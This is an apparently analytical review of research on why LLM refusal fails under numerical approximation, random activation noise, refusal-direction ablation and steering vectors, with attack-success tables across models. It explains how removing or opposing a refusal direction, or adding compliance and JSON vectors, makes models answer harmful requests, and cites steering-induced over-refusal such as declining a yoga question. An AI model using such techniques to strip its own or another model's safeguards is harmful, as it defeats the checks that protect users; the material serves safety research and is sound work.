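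Random noise is also a rough imitation of the real techniques. Zeroing half the entries before the up-projection produces a typical error of about 0.096 per entry, according to the distribution fitted for Llama-3.1. That is larger than the 0.075 from the random noise in the main result, yet perplexity under TEAL rose only to 8.57. TEAL changes only entries that were already small, while random noise changes all of them. TEAL is therefore a better test of whether refusal can fail while quality holds, but Zhang and colleagues report TEAL results for only one model.

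### Errors in early and late layers

Zhang and colleagues next varied which layers received the noise. They report that errors in the first few layers cause nearly all of the weakening in refusal. They found that the sensitive layers, numbered from zero, were 0 to 3 in the Llama and Phi models, 0 to 6 in Mistral-7B, and 0 to 4 in the rest.

The description of the experiment is inconsistent. The formula adds noise to the first k layers and leaves the rest exact, but in the explanation of the figure, k = 1 means that every layer has noise and the highest k means that only the last layer does. If the formula is right, the experiment shows that noise in the early layers is enough to weaken refusal. If the explanation is right, it shows that noise in the later layers alone does little harm. Either finding could be true of a model without the other.

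Under either reading, the number of noisy layers changes along with their position. A cleaner test would add noise to one block of four layers at a time, at different depths, and scale the noise to the activations. The running sum generally gets longer with depth, so an MLP error of fixed size is a larger share of it in layer 1 than in layer 30. Early errors also pass through more layers, any of which might amplify them.

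The result may still be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with a safety check based on clusters. The first layers mostly represent wording, so noise there might weaken refusal by distorting the representation of the words before the model has worked out what the request means. In that case, the model's outward behavior would be the same, but the noise wouldn't have moved the prompt from a harmful region to a benign one.

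### Scattering or a shift

Zhang and colleagues claim that harmful prompts move into the benign region, based on first-layer activations from Llama-2-7B-chat. They took harmful prompts from AdvBench and benign ones from Alpaca, which differ in many ways besides harmfulness. In their MDS plot, the two groups were clearly separate before approximation and overlapped heavily afterwards. They also cite a drop in average similarity among the harmful prompts, from 0.52 to 0.40.

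A short calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows how little that fall reveals about direction. Take two harmful prompts whose activations have the same length |h| and a cosine similarity of c. Approximation adds an error of length |e| to each. Suppose the two errors are independent and have no preferred direction. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, random vectors are nearly always close to right angles with one another and with any fixed vector. The product of the two activations therefore hardly changes, but each activation gets longer, from |h| to √(|h|² + |e|²). Dividing by the new lengths gives

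new similarity ≈ c × |h|² / (|h|² + |e|²)

A fall from 0.52 to 0.40 requires the fraction to be 0.77, so |e|² must be 0.3 times |h|², which makes the error about 55% as long as the activation. An error of that size would produce the whole fall without any movement toward the benign group.

An error of 55% is large. On Llama-3.1, the headline noise before the up-projection was only about 21% of the typical entry size there (0.075 against 0.35), and by the formula an error of that proportion would lower 0.52 only to 0.50. But these figures come from a different model and from a point inside the MLP, which may enlarge the error before adding it to the running sum. Zhang and colleagues don't name the approximation behind the plot or report the length of the activations, so readers can't tell from the paper whether 55% is realistic.

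A directed shift could also explain the fall, and with a much smaller error. Suppose every harmful activation has length 1 and consists of a part shared by all harmful prompts and a part particular to each prompt, with all these parts at right angles to one another. A similarity of 0.52 means that the shared part has a squared length of 0.52 and the particular part 0.48. If the same error shortens the shared part of every harmful activation from 0.72 to 0.57, the similarity becomes 0.32/(0.32 + 0.48) = 0.40. This error is only about 16% as long as the original activation. The harmful prompts move together without scattering, so the distances between them don't change. If the benign group lies in the direction of the shift, they move toward it.

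So the same two numbers are consistent with the harmful group either spreading out in place or moving without spreading. Other measurements would distinguish these two explanations of the lost refusals. Random scattering leaves the centre of the harmful group almost where it was, because errors in all directions cancel in the average, whereas a shift toward the benign group brings the two centres closer. Zhang and colleagues report neither the distance between the centres nor the average similarity between harmful and benign prompts.

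The overlap in the plot is also inconclusive, because the groups could overlap there and still be separable in the full activations. Independent errors add about 2|e|² to the squared distance between every pair of prompts, whether they are in the same group or not. This makes all the distances more alike, so a method that reduces the activations to two dimensions may show the groups overlapping. But along any one direction in 4,096 dimensions, a random error is typically only 1/64 of |e|. If |e| is 55% of the activation's length, a prompt would typically move by less than 1% of that length along the line joining the two groups' centres. A linear probe could still classify most prompts correctly if the groups were originally well separated along that line. Training a probe on the exact activations and testing it on the approximated ones would show whether the approximation removed the information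 that separates the groups.

If the errors scatter activations, harmful prompts at layer 1 mostly stay on their own side, and the later layers must turn the disturbance into an answer instead of a refusal. If the errors shift activations toward the benign region, the real techniques must produce errors that many harmful prompts share. Rounding and polynomials could do that, but independent random noise can't, at least in the layer where it enters. Random noise still weakened refusal in all ten models, so refusal can fail without a systematic push toward the benign region in the errors themselves, although later layers may convert random noise into such a push.

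Zhang and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless requests, which should rise if the error scatters the activations. They also don't compare the harmful prompts that the model answered with those it still refused. If movement toward the benign group causes the lost refusals, the answered prompts should have moved further.

### Noise throughout the model

Nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the same techniques and models. The closest independent work is *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025). Shahani and Scheutz added Gaussian noise to the activations at every layer, drawing fresh noise each time the model ran. They used harmful instructions from a set compiled by Arditi and colleagues, and a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged the replies. For each model, they looked for noise levels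 high enough to change the results but low enough to leave the text coherent, then ran twelve trials at each level with different random seeds.

| Model | Harmful replies, no noise | Highest average with noise | Standard deviation of that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
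| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

The noise levels differ by a factor of 300 across models, but they don't show how much more robust one model is than another, because activations are much larger in some models and Shahani and Scheutz don't report the noise relative to activation size. The two studies' noise levels aren't comparable even for the same model. Shahani and Scheutz's highest level for Llama-3.1 was about an eighth of the level at which ASR peaked in Zhang and colleagues' study, which added noise only inside the MLP.

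The increases, at most about 30 percentage points, are smaller than those Zhang and colleagues found. Still, both studies found increases, even though they used different requests, different judges and mostly different models. Shahani and Scheutz acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may mistake incoherent text for harmful text, so they checked replies by hand. Qwen2's rate of harmful replies peaked at 26% and dropped to 19% at the next noise level, the same rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues describe.

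Qwen2.5 7B was an exception. It went straight from coherent refusals to broken output, without giving harmful answers at any noise level in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its developers made refusal more robust by rewarding harmlessness during reinforcement learning, when the model learns from scores on its own replies. Zhang and colleagues' results make this less likely. In their tests of the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, noise raised ASR from zero to 37% with almost no change in perplexity. But the models differ in size and the two studies added noise at different places, and either difference might explain the 7B result.

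Shahani and Scheutz also asked whether longer training makes a behaviour more resistant to noise. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemma 2B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varying the number of different examples and the number of passes through them. Under strong noise, all the versions had similar scores. The experiment didn't train any model to refuse, although their abstract presents the result as a finding that deeper safety training gives no extra protection. It shows that noise can wipe out the gains from more fine-tuning on a harmless skill. Refusal might then fail early simply because developers add it late in training, an explanation that doesn't depend on a harmful cluster or benign region.

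To test reasoning, Shahani and Scheutz used a version of Llama-3.1 8B further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each run consisted of 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 4 of them without noise and an average of 3.2 to 4.2 at noise levels from 0.004 to 0.006. The average fell to 1.8 at 0.007 and 0.8 at 0.008. They conclude that reasoning remains largely intact, because the noisy solutions usually kept a sensible structure and either contained arithmetic errors or ran out of space. The scores support that conclusion only at noise levels up to 0.006.

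Their figures also cast doubt on the idea that safety always fails before utility. At a noise level of 0.007, the ordinary Llama-3.1 8B chat model gave harmful replies to 1.8% of requests, hardly more than the 1% it gave without noise. At the same level, the reasoning version had already lost more than half its AIME score. The comparison is rough because it uses only 15 problems and two models with the same architecture but different training. The reasoning version couldn't be used for both tests because it answered 71% of the harmful requests even without noise. Still, a small error has many chances to spoil a long calculation, and perplexity on encyclopedia text doesn't measure that. Whether refusal fails first may depend largely on which other ability the researchers compare it with.

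Noise can also make a model refuse more. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) covers models that run activations through the same layers repeatedly. Adding noise removed some of their refusals to AdvBench and other safety prompts. But the reasoning versions of one family, Ouro, stopped reasoning and opened with a one-line refusal, so their refusal rate went up. The noise had no preferred direction, and refusals increased because it happened to change the style of these models' replies.

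## Intervening on the refusal direction

Random noise changes every entry of an activation, so when a refusal disappears, researchers can't tell which part of the change caused it. They can narrow this down by changing one component of the activation and leaving the rest alone. They usually derive that component from the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

### From two groups to one direction

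Arditi and colleagues run a chat model on harmful and harmless instructions, average each group's activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful prompt) − (1/m) Σ x(harmless prompt)

Here n and m are the numbers of prompts. The vector r runs from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Arditi and colleagues call its direction the refusal direction, but the formula does not involve refusal. Any two groups with different average activations, such as recipes and poems, would also produce such a vector. The name is justified only if changing the activation along r changes whether the model refuses.

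Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that they average (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Then r, the difference between the averages, is (4, 0), which points along the first axis. The second axis stands for anything on which the groups don't differ on average, such as prompt length. If the model refuses whenever the first entry is above 2, halfway between the two averages, then it refuses a harmful prompt at (3, 2), whose first entry is 1 above the threshold.

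An error of (−1.5, 0.2) moves this prompt to (1.5, 2.2), across the boundary, and the model answers it. An error of (0.2, −1.5) has the same length, about 1.51, but moves the prompt to (3.2, 0.5), and the model still refuses. This second error also brings the prompt closer to the centre of the harmful group, to 0.94 units away, down from 1.41. Only the part of the error along r affects refusal, and it changes the outcome only if it carries the prompt across the boundary. This would explain how two approximations with almost identical error sizes, like BumbleBee and 8-bit SmoothQuant in Zhang and colleagues' tests, could produce very different attack success rates.

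The example simply assumes that refusal depends on the first axis. In a real model, researchers have to test that.

### Removing and adding the component

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed r from 128 harmful instructions from four datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They then intervened in two ways while the model ran.

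Removal sets the activations' component along r to zero throughout the model and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. In the example, the harmful prompt at (3, 2) moves to (0, 2). If refusal requires the component along r, removing it should make the model start answering harmful requests. Addition shifts the activations of a harmless prompt by r, moving a prompt at (0, 1) to (4, 1), the centre of the harmful group. If the component is enough to cause refusal, adding it should make the model start refusing harmless requests.

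Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful instructions. Removing the component along r made them refuse far less often and give replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe. Adding r made them refuse harmless Alpaca instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

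General damage to the models does not explain the lost refusals well. In the largest model of each family, removing the refusal direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson reports a similar result for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed its score on moral judgments.

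These experiments are the best evidence that refusal depends on where an activation lies relative to the two groups. Probes could show only that the activation contained enough information to sort the prompts. But the interventions move activations much farther than is needed to cross the boundary. In the example, the harmful prompt's activation has to move just over one unit for the model to answer, and removal moves it three. Removal also acts at every layer and exactly along r, whereas numerical error is not directed along r. The experiments therefore show that movement along r can stop a refusal, but not that approximation causes enough of that movement to do so.

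They also don't show that the line between the groups controls refusal in every layer. Each layer and template token gives a different r, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that changed refusal most effectively while disturbing little else. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that in many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most vectors computed this way had too many side effects to pass such a test. Two groups can therefore be well separated at a layer even if the line between them can't be used to control refusal there without many side effects. This matters for Zhang and colleagues' account because their plot of overlapping groups comes from the first layer, and they didn't test whether moving activations along the line between the groups there affects refusal.

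### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The added vector may have made the yoga request look dangerous to the model, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the model then produced a reason. We can't tell which from the way r is computed, because chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts used to compute it and answer nearly all the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

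Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful prompts that each of three models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B) had answered and harmless prompts that it had refused. For each prompt, they read the activation at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction.

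At each position they computed the centres of two reference groups, refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts. They then scored each exception by

s = cos(x, centre of refused harmful) − cos(x, centre of answered harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score means that the activation x is more similar to the refused harmful prompts. These are the average results:

| Prompt | More similar at the end of the instruction to | More similar just before the reply to |
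|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful prompts | answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | answered harmless prompts | refused harmful prompts |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and after the template they group by whether the model will refuse or answer. The table gives the overall pattern, but in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. The zero threshold is also used for convenience, and Zhao and colleagues note that the real groups are probably fuzzy and overlapping.

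Refusal also depends on the template tokens. When Zhao and colleagues left out the ones that come after the instruction, refusal of AdvBench requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama-3, and by 15 to 17 points in the other two models. The generic template in Zhang and colleagues' tests may therefore have made refusal easier to disrupt.

Zhao and colleagues next computed a difference of averages at each position. They call the difference at the end of the instruction the harmfulness direction and the one just before the reply the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, so they are almost at right angles. Adding either one made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Both worked best around a third of the way through the model. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction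 was much less effective.

Both directions can cause refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task that would distinguish their effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

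This shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of the request. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. On harmless requests, subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", which in this task means that the request could cause harm. A vector that controls only whether the model declines a request shouldn't have this effect, so the refusal direction probably also promotes negative words such as "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that it mainly encodes surface-level refusal cues.

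The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction computed from prompts about hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.60 to those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model classify all the hateful or violent test prompts as harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning had this effect on only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction across all categories on 52%. An error that prevents the model from detecting one kind of harm may therefore leave its detection of others intact.

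### Testing the separation on more models

Zhao and colleagues took their harm labels from datasets, so a prompt that a model answers "despite its harmfulness" might be mislabelled. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) gets around this by using disagreements between 15 chat models. It compares two models at a time on the prompts that only one of them refused. If a score computed from activations reflects only the request, it should rank these prompts similarly in both models. If it reflects the decision to refuse, each model's score should be higher for the prompts that model refused.

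They measured this with

Π = AUC(A) + AUC(B) − 1

where AUC(A) is the probability that model A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and AUC(B) is the same for model B. If the two models have identical scores, Π is zero, because every prompt that A refused is one that B answered. For comparison, each model's own probability of starting with a refusal phrase gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

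Scores from the end of the instruction were largely shared across models, while scores from just before the reply followed each model's own decisions. This supports Zhao and colleagues' separation on a much wider range of models. The test can't detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

The harmfulness signal was fragile. When Mishra and colleagues reworded prompts or added persuasive framing, a word-frequency classifier outperformed Latent Guard in every model at ranking the prompts by harm. Latent Guard is the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built from activations at the end of the instruction. More flexible probes at the same position did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples, and they caught fewer harmful prompts than the models themselves refused. The activation at the end of the instruction may therefore encode harm mostly to the extent that the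 wording reveals it.

Scores from just before the reply flagged 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' refusals flagged 32%, with both flagging the same number of harmless prompts. But those scores follow the decision to refuse, and part of the gain came from refusals that the phrase-matching detector missed.

Other evidence suggests that harm recognition and refusal happen at different depths. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers. The change in the activation that accompanies refusal is almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. *HARC* (2026) finds that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B varies with depth and is lowest in the late layers. An average such as Zhao and colleagues' 0.1 can hide that variation.

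The harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, but they are connected, since adding the harmfulness direction can make an intact model refuse. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) broke this connection by disabling the attention components that carry out refusal. Greatly strengthening the harm signal then left the refusal rate at zero and made the replies more explicit and toxic.

Reblitz-Richardson tested which information refusal uses in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. A single harm direction affected refusal about as much as a broader set of moral directions did, whereas moral judgments drew on more of the broader set. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside that set. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal did respond to broader moral content, so the OLMo-3 result may not hold for other model families.

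### Two ways to reach the benign region

Zhang and colleagues' phrase "benign regions" therefore covers two failures. An error might make the model represent a harmful request as harmless and so answer it. Or the model might still represent the request as harmful, but the error disrupts the step that turns that representation into a refusal. The attack success rate would be the same in both cases.

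Zhao and colleagues found examples of the second failure that involved no numerical error. Many of the harmful prompts that Llama-2 answered still had positive harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction, and some of the harmless prompts that it refused had clearly negative scores.

Zhang and colleagues read activations only at the last token, where prompts tend to group by whether the model is about to refuse. In the later layers, if an answered harmful prompt falls among the benign ones at that token, this shows little more than that the model answered it. It doesn't show that the model mistook the request for a harmless one. However, their plot shows the first layer of Llama-2, before strong refusal signals appear, so its overlap is weak evidence of a failure either to recognize harm or to trigger refusal.

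Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by comparing exact and approximated copies of a model at both positions. If approximation stops the model from representing harmful requests as harmful, the prompts it answers should lose their harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. If approximation disrupts only refusal, that signal should remain while the one before the reply changes. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal might therefore catch harmful requests in the second case but not the first. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that such a monitor would miss many reworded requests even without approximation.

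### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They found one direction that works in each model but did not establish whether there are others.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for vectors that made the model refuse when added and answer when removed, with little effect on harmless prompts. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such vectors. A cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular basis vectors with no negative weights. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the least effective directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

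A single mechanism can produce many effective directions. In the two-dimensional example, only the first axis matters, yet removing the component along the diagonal (1, 1) moves the harmful prompt from (3, 2) to (0.5, −0.5), which is also across the boundary. Removing the component along the second axis moves it to (3, 0), which is still on the harmful side. So an effective direction at right angles to r is better evidence of a second mechanism than one that overlaps with r.

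In a model with many layers, two perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

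Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily increased the share of harmful requests answered, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction. Removing several difference-of-averages vectors from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that at least this model has more than one mechanism for refusal. But each search used the same target replies, which were generated by intervening on the original refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

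Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training to refuse disguised harmful requests, then compared its activations before and after. They fitted a linear map to the change and split the map into perpendicular directions ordered by size. The largest direction predicted refusal. Smaller ones responded to features of the disguises, such as words that set up a fictional scene, and affected refusal partly by strengthening or weakening the largest one.

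Removing one of the small directions made the model stop refusing a particular type of disguised request, though it still refused others. Removing the largest direction eliminated the refusals that the model had learned. These results support the view that several signals feed into one dominant direction, which is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' results. The analysis covers only what one round of training added to one model, and excludes any recognition of harm that the model had already learned.

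Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of refusals, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed a direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

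Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the models refused more harmful and harmless requests together. The wording of the replies differed, though. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. The main comparison uses strengths at which most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so the refusal rates had little room to differ. Some directions took effect more gradually.

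Removal gave a different result. This table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed from all eleven categories together | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A simple model accounts for both results. Suppose that each category's direction is the sum of a part common to all categories and a part of its own, that all these parts are orthogonal, and that a refused prompt differs from the benign average by its category's direction. A similarity of 0.5 between categories means the two parts are equally long. Adding any category's direction pushes the activation along the common part, and adding more of it compensates for the share that lies along the category's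 own part. But removing one category's direction removes only half of the common part from another category's prompts, while removing the average of all eleven directions removes all of it.

This may also explain why the table seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' results. They computed their direction from four sources of harmful prompts, and they counted refusals only on harmful requests after removing it. Their direction may therefore have been close to the part that those requests share.

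Joad and colleagues found further support for a common part using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features from a large learned set. Some features recurred across refusal categories, and many others belonged to only one or a few. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the general safety direction made refusals collapse across the safety categories, but in their table it reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and 14.1% of Llama's. The claim and the figures are hard to reconcile unless the test contained few safety requests.

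How much a single direction dominates refusal seems to depend on the model and its training. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) isolated the change that safety training makes to activations on harmful prompts but not harmless ones, and compared the main direction of that change with the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues. The average similarity was 0.86 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that one direction dominates because the training examples are uniform. It measured stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation, and found values of about 1 to 3 for refusals. Training on refusals with more varied openings could raise that number and make removing a single direction less effective.

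*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more directions for wrongly refused harmless prompts than for refused harmful prompts. A numerical error that weakens refusal of harmful requests might therefore leave many mistaken refusals in place.

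## Shifts caused by steering vectors and by jailbreak prompts

Arditi and colleagues moved activations along the refusal direction to control refusal. Numerical error isn't aimed at refusal, so shifts made for other purposes are a better comparison. Developers sometimes add a vector to a model's activations to change its tone or output format, and users shift activations whenever they reword a prompt.

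### Steering toward compliance or JSON

Activation steering adds a vector v to the activation h at chosen layers while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and the model's weights don't change. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might want to use in *Steering Externalities*. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply, then found the main direction separating the two sets of activations. For the JSON vector, they ran 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON, a text format that programs can read, and averaged the difference in activations. Neither set of instructions was meant to contain harmful requests.

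Both vectors did their jobs. The compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests in all three models tested, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the models also gave more harmful replies to the 400 plain requests in HarmBench:

| Model | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 16% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 38.5% | 20% |
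| Gemma-7B | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% |

The compliance result isn't surprising, since that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more relevant to numerical error because that vector was built without any reference to refusal. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of Llama-3 with and without steering and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the reply, especially for harmful requests. The JSON vector may therefore weaken refusal by making the reply open with a bracket instead of an apology, without making the model represent the request as harmless.

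Xiong and colleagues argue that the vectors make harmful requests look harmless. They made t-SNE plots, which they describe as qualitative, of Llama-3's activations at layer 30, near the end of the model, and drew a line between the harmful and harmless prompts. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful points across the line, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. Yet the compliance vector produced almost twice as many harmful replies, which would be unexpected if crossing the line caused the lost refusals. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the compliance vector cut refusals from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut them only to 83%. These figures depend heavily on the refusal detector, since a second one put the unsteered rate at 25% instead of 86%, but the compliance vector still cut refusals more under that detector.

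The plots have another weakness, which is that they compare steered harmful prompts with unsteered harmless ones. In a deployed model, the vector would be added to both. For any two prompts,

(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

so a constant vector can't bring the groups closer together at the layer where it enters. It moves both groups past a boundary that stays where it was. If the model refuses when some weighted sum w · h exceeds a threshold, steering adds α(w · v) to every prompt's score, and harmful prompts with scores just above the threshold can drop below it. The JSON vector differs slightly, because Xiong and colleagues adjusted its strength at each token to bring the activation's component along the vector to a fixed value. This erases differences along that one direction and leaves the others alone.

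A threshold would also explain why the same vector increases harmful replies more for some prompts than for others. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 50 plain requests produced no harmful replies without the compliance vector and three with it. When an attack program rewrote the requests, the rate of harmful replies was 62% without steering and 84% with it. The rewritten requests that the model still refused without steering were probably closer to the threshold than the plain ones.

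### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested which steering vectors weaken refusal, using vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and self-awareness. They made each vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations on opposing answers to multiple-choice questions about the trait. They then steered six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them harmful requests from JailbreakBench. On plain requests, the attack success rate (ASR) usually changed by less than 15 points. When they added simple wording meant to discourage refusal, some vectors raised the ASR by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

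The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. For example, steering a model toward coordinating with other AI systems made it refuse more. The cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. Li and colleagues measured each vector's effect by

slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

and compared it with the similarity. On plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in every model, so vectors that pointed away from refusal raised the ASR and vectors that pointed toward it lowered the ASR. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors. In the smallest model, it also disappeared under one of the two kinds of added wording.

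General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues tested three of the vectors on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in four of the six models the score moved by at most 3.2 points. It moved by up to 8.5 points in Llama-2-7B and up to 12.3 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the 12.3-point change was an improvement.

Li and colleagues also counted how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests when steered with the vectors for two traits. The vector aligned with the refusal direction sharply raised these false refusals, and the opposed vector lowered them. We'd expect this if a constant vector shifts the activations for all prompts along the same line. The result also supports using false refusals to tell whether numerical error scatters activations or pushes them steadily away from refusal, since a steady push should make false refusals rarer.

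If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing the overlap should repair it. Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction r̂ before steering:

v_new = v − (v · r̂) r̂

The average size of the change in ASR shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points under one kind of added wording. The overlap can predict most of the differences between vectors, yet it accounts for little of their effect. This may be because a vector that opposes this refusal direction tends to oppose others too, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found. Overlap with one direction would then indicate overlap with the rest, but removing the overlap with that one would leave the rest in place. Li and colleagues add that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

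Their measure may also understate the repair. It averages absolute changes, which stay above zero if replies change for unrelated reasons. With about 100 requests, one changed reply moves the ASR by about one point, and the average change on plain requests was only 1.5 to 4.2 points to begin with.

### Separating the damage from the purpose

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better component to remove. They started from each steering vector and used optimization to find one direction whose removal would restore the first words of refusals to harmful requests. The corrected vector also had to produce nearly the same text as the original on prompts about the trait, and had to avoid making refusals of harmless requests more likely.

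They tested vectors for three traits on plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak prompt, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Three of the six kinds played no part in the search. The table gives the average ASR:

| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
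| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors still had between 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average, so most of the lost safety came from a part of the vector that the trait didn't need. But the two parts are still entangled. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals in one test on Llama-3.1, false refusals rose by 13 points. When they dropped both constraints, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model's score on the trait fell below its unsteered level.

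Both Qwen models gave fewer harmful replies with the corrected vectors than with no vector. Deleting a damaging component can't explain that by itself, because using no vector should then work at least as well. The rest of the vector must have strengthened refusal or disrupted the jailbreak prompts. The search could have favoured such a result, since its objective rewarded refusal above the unsteered level.

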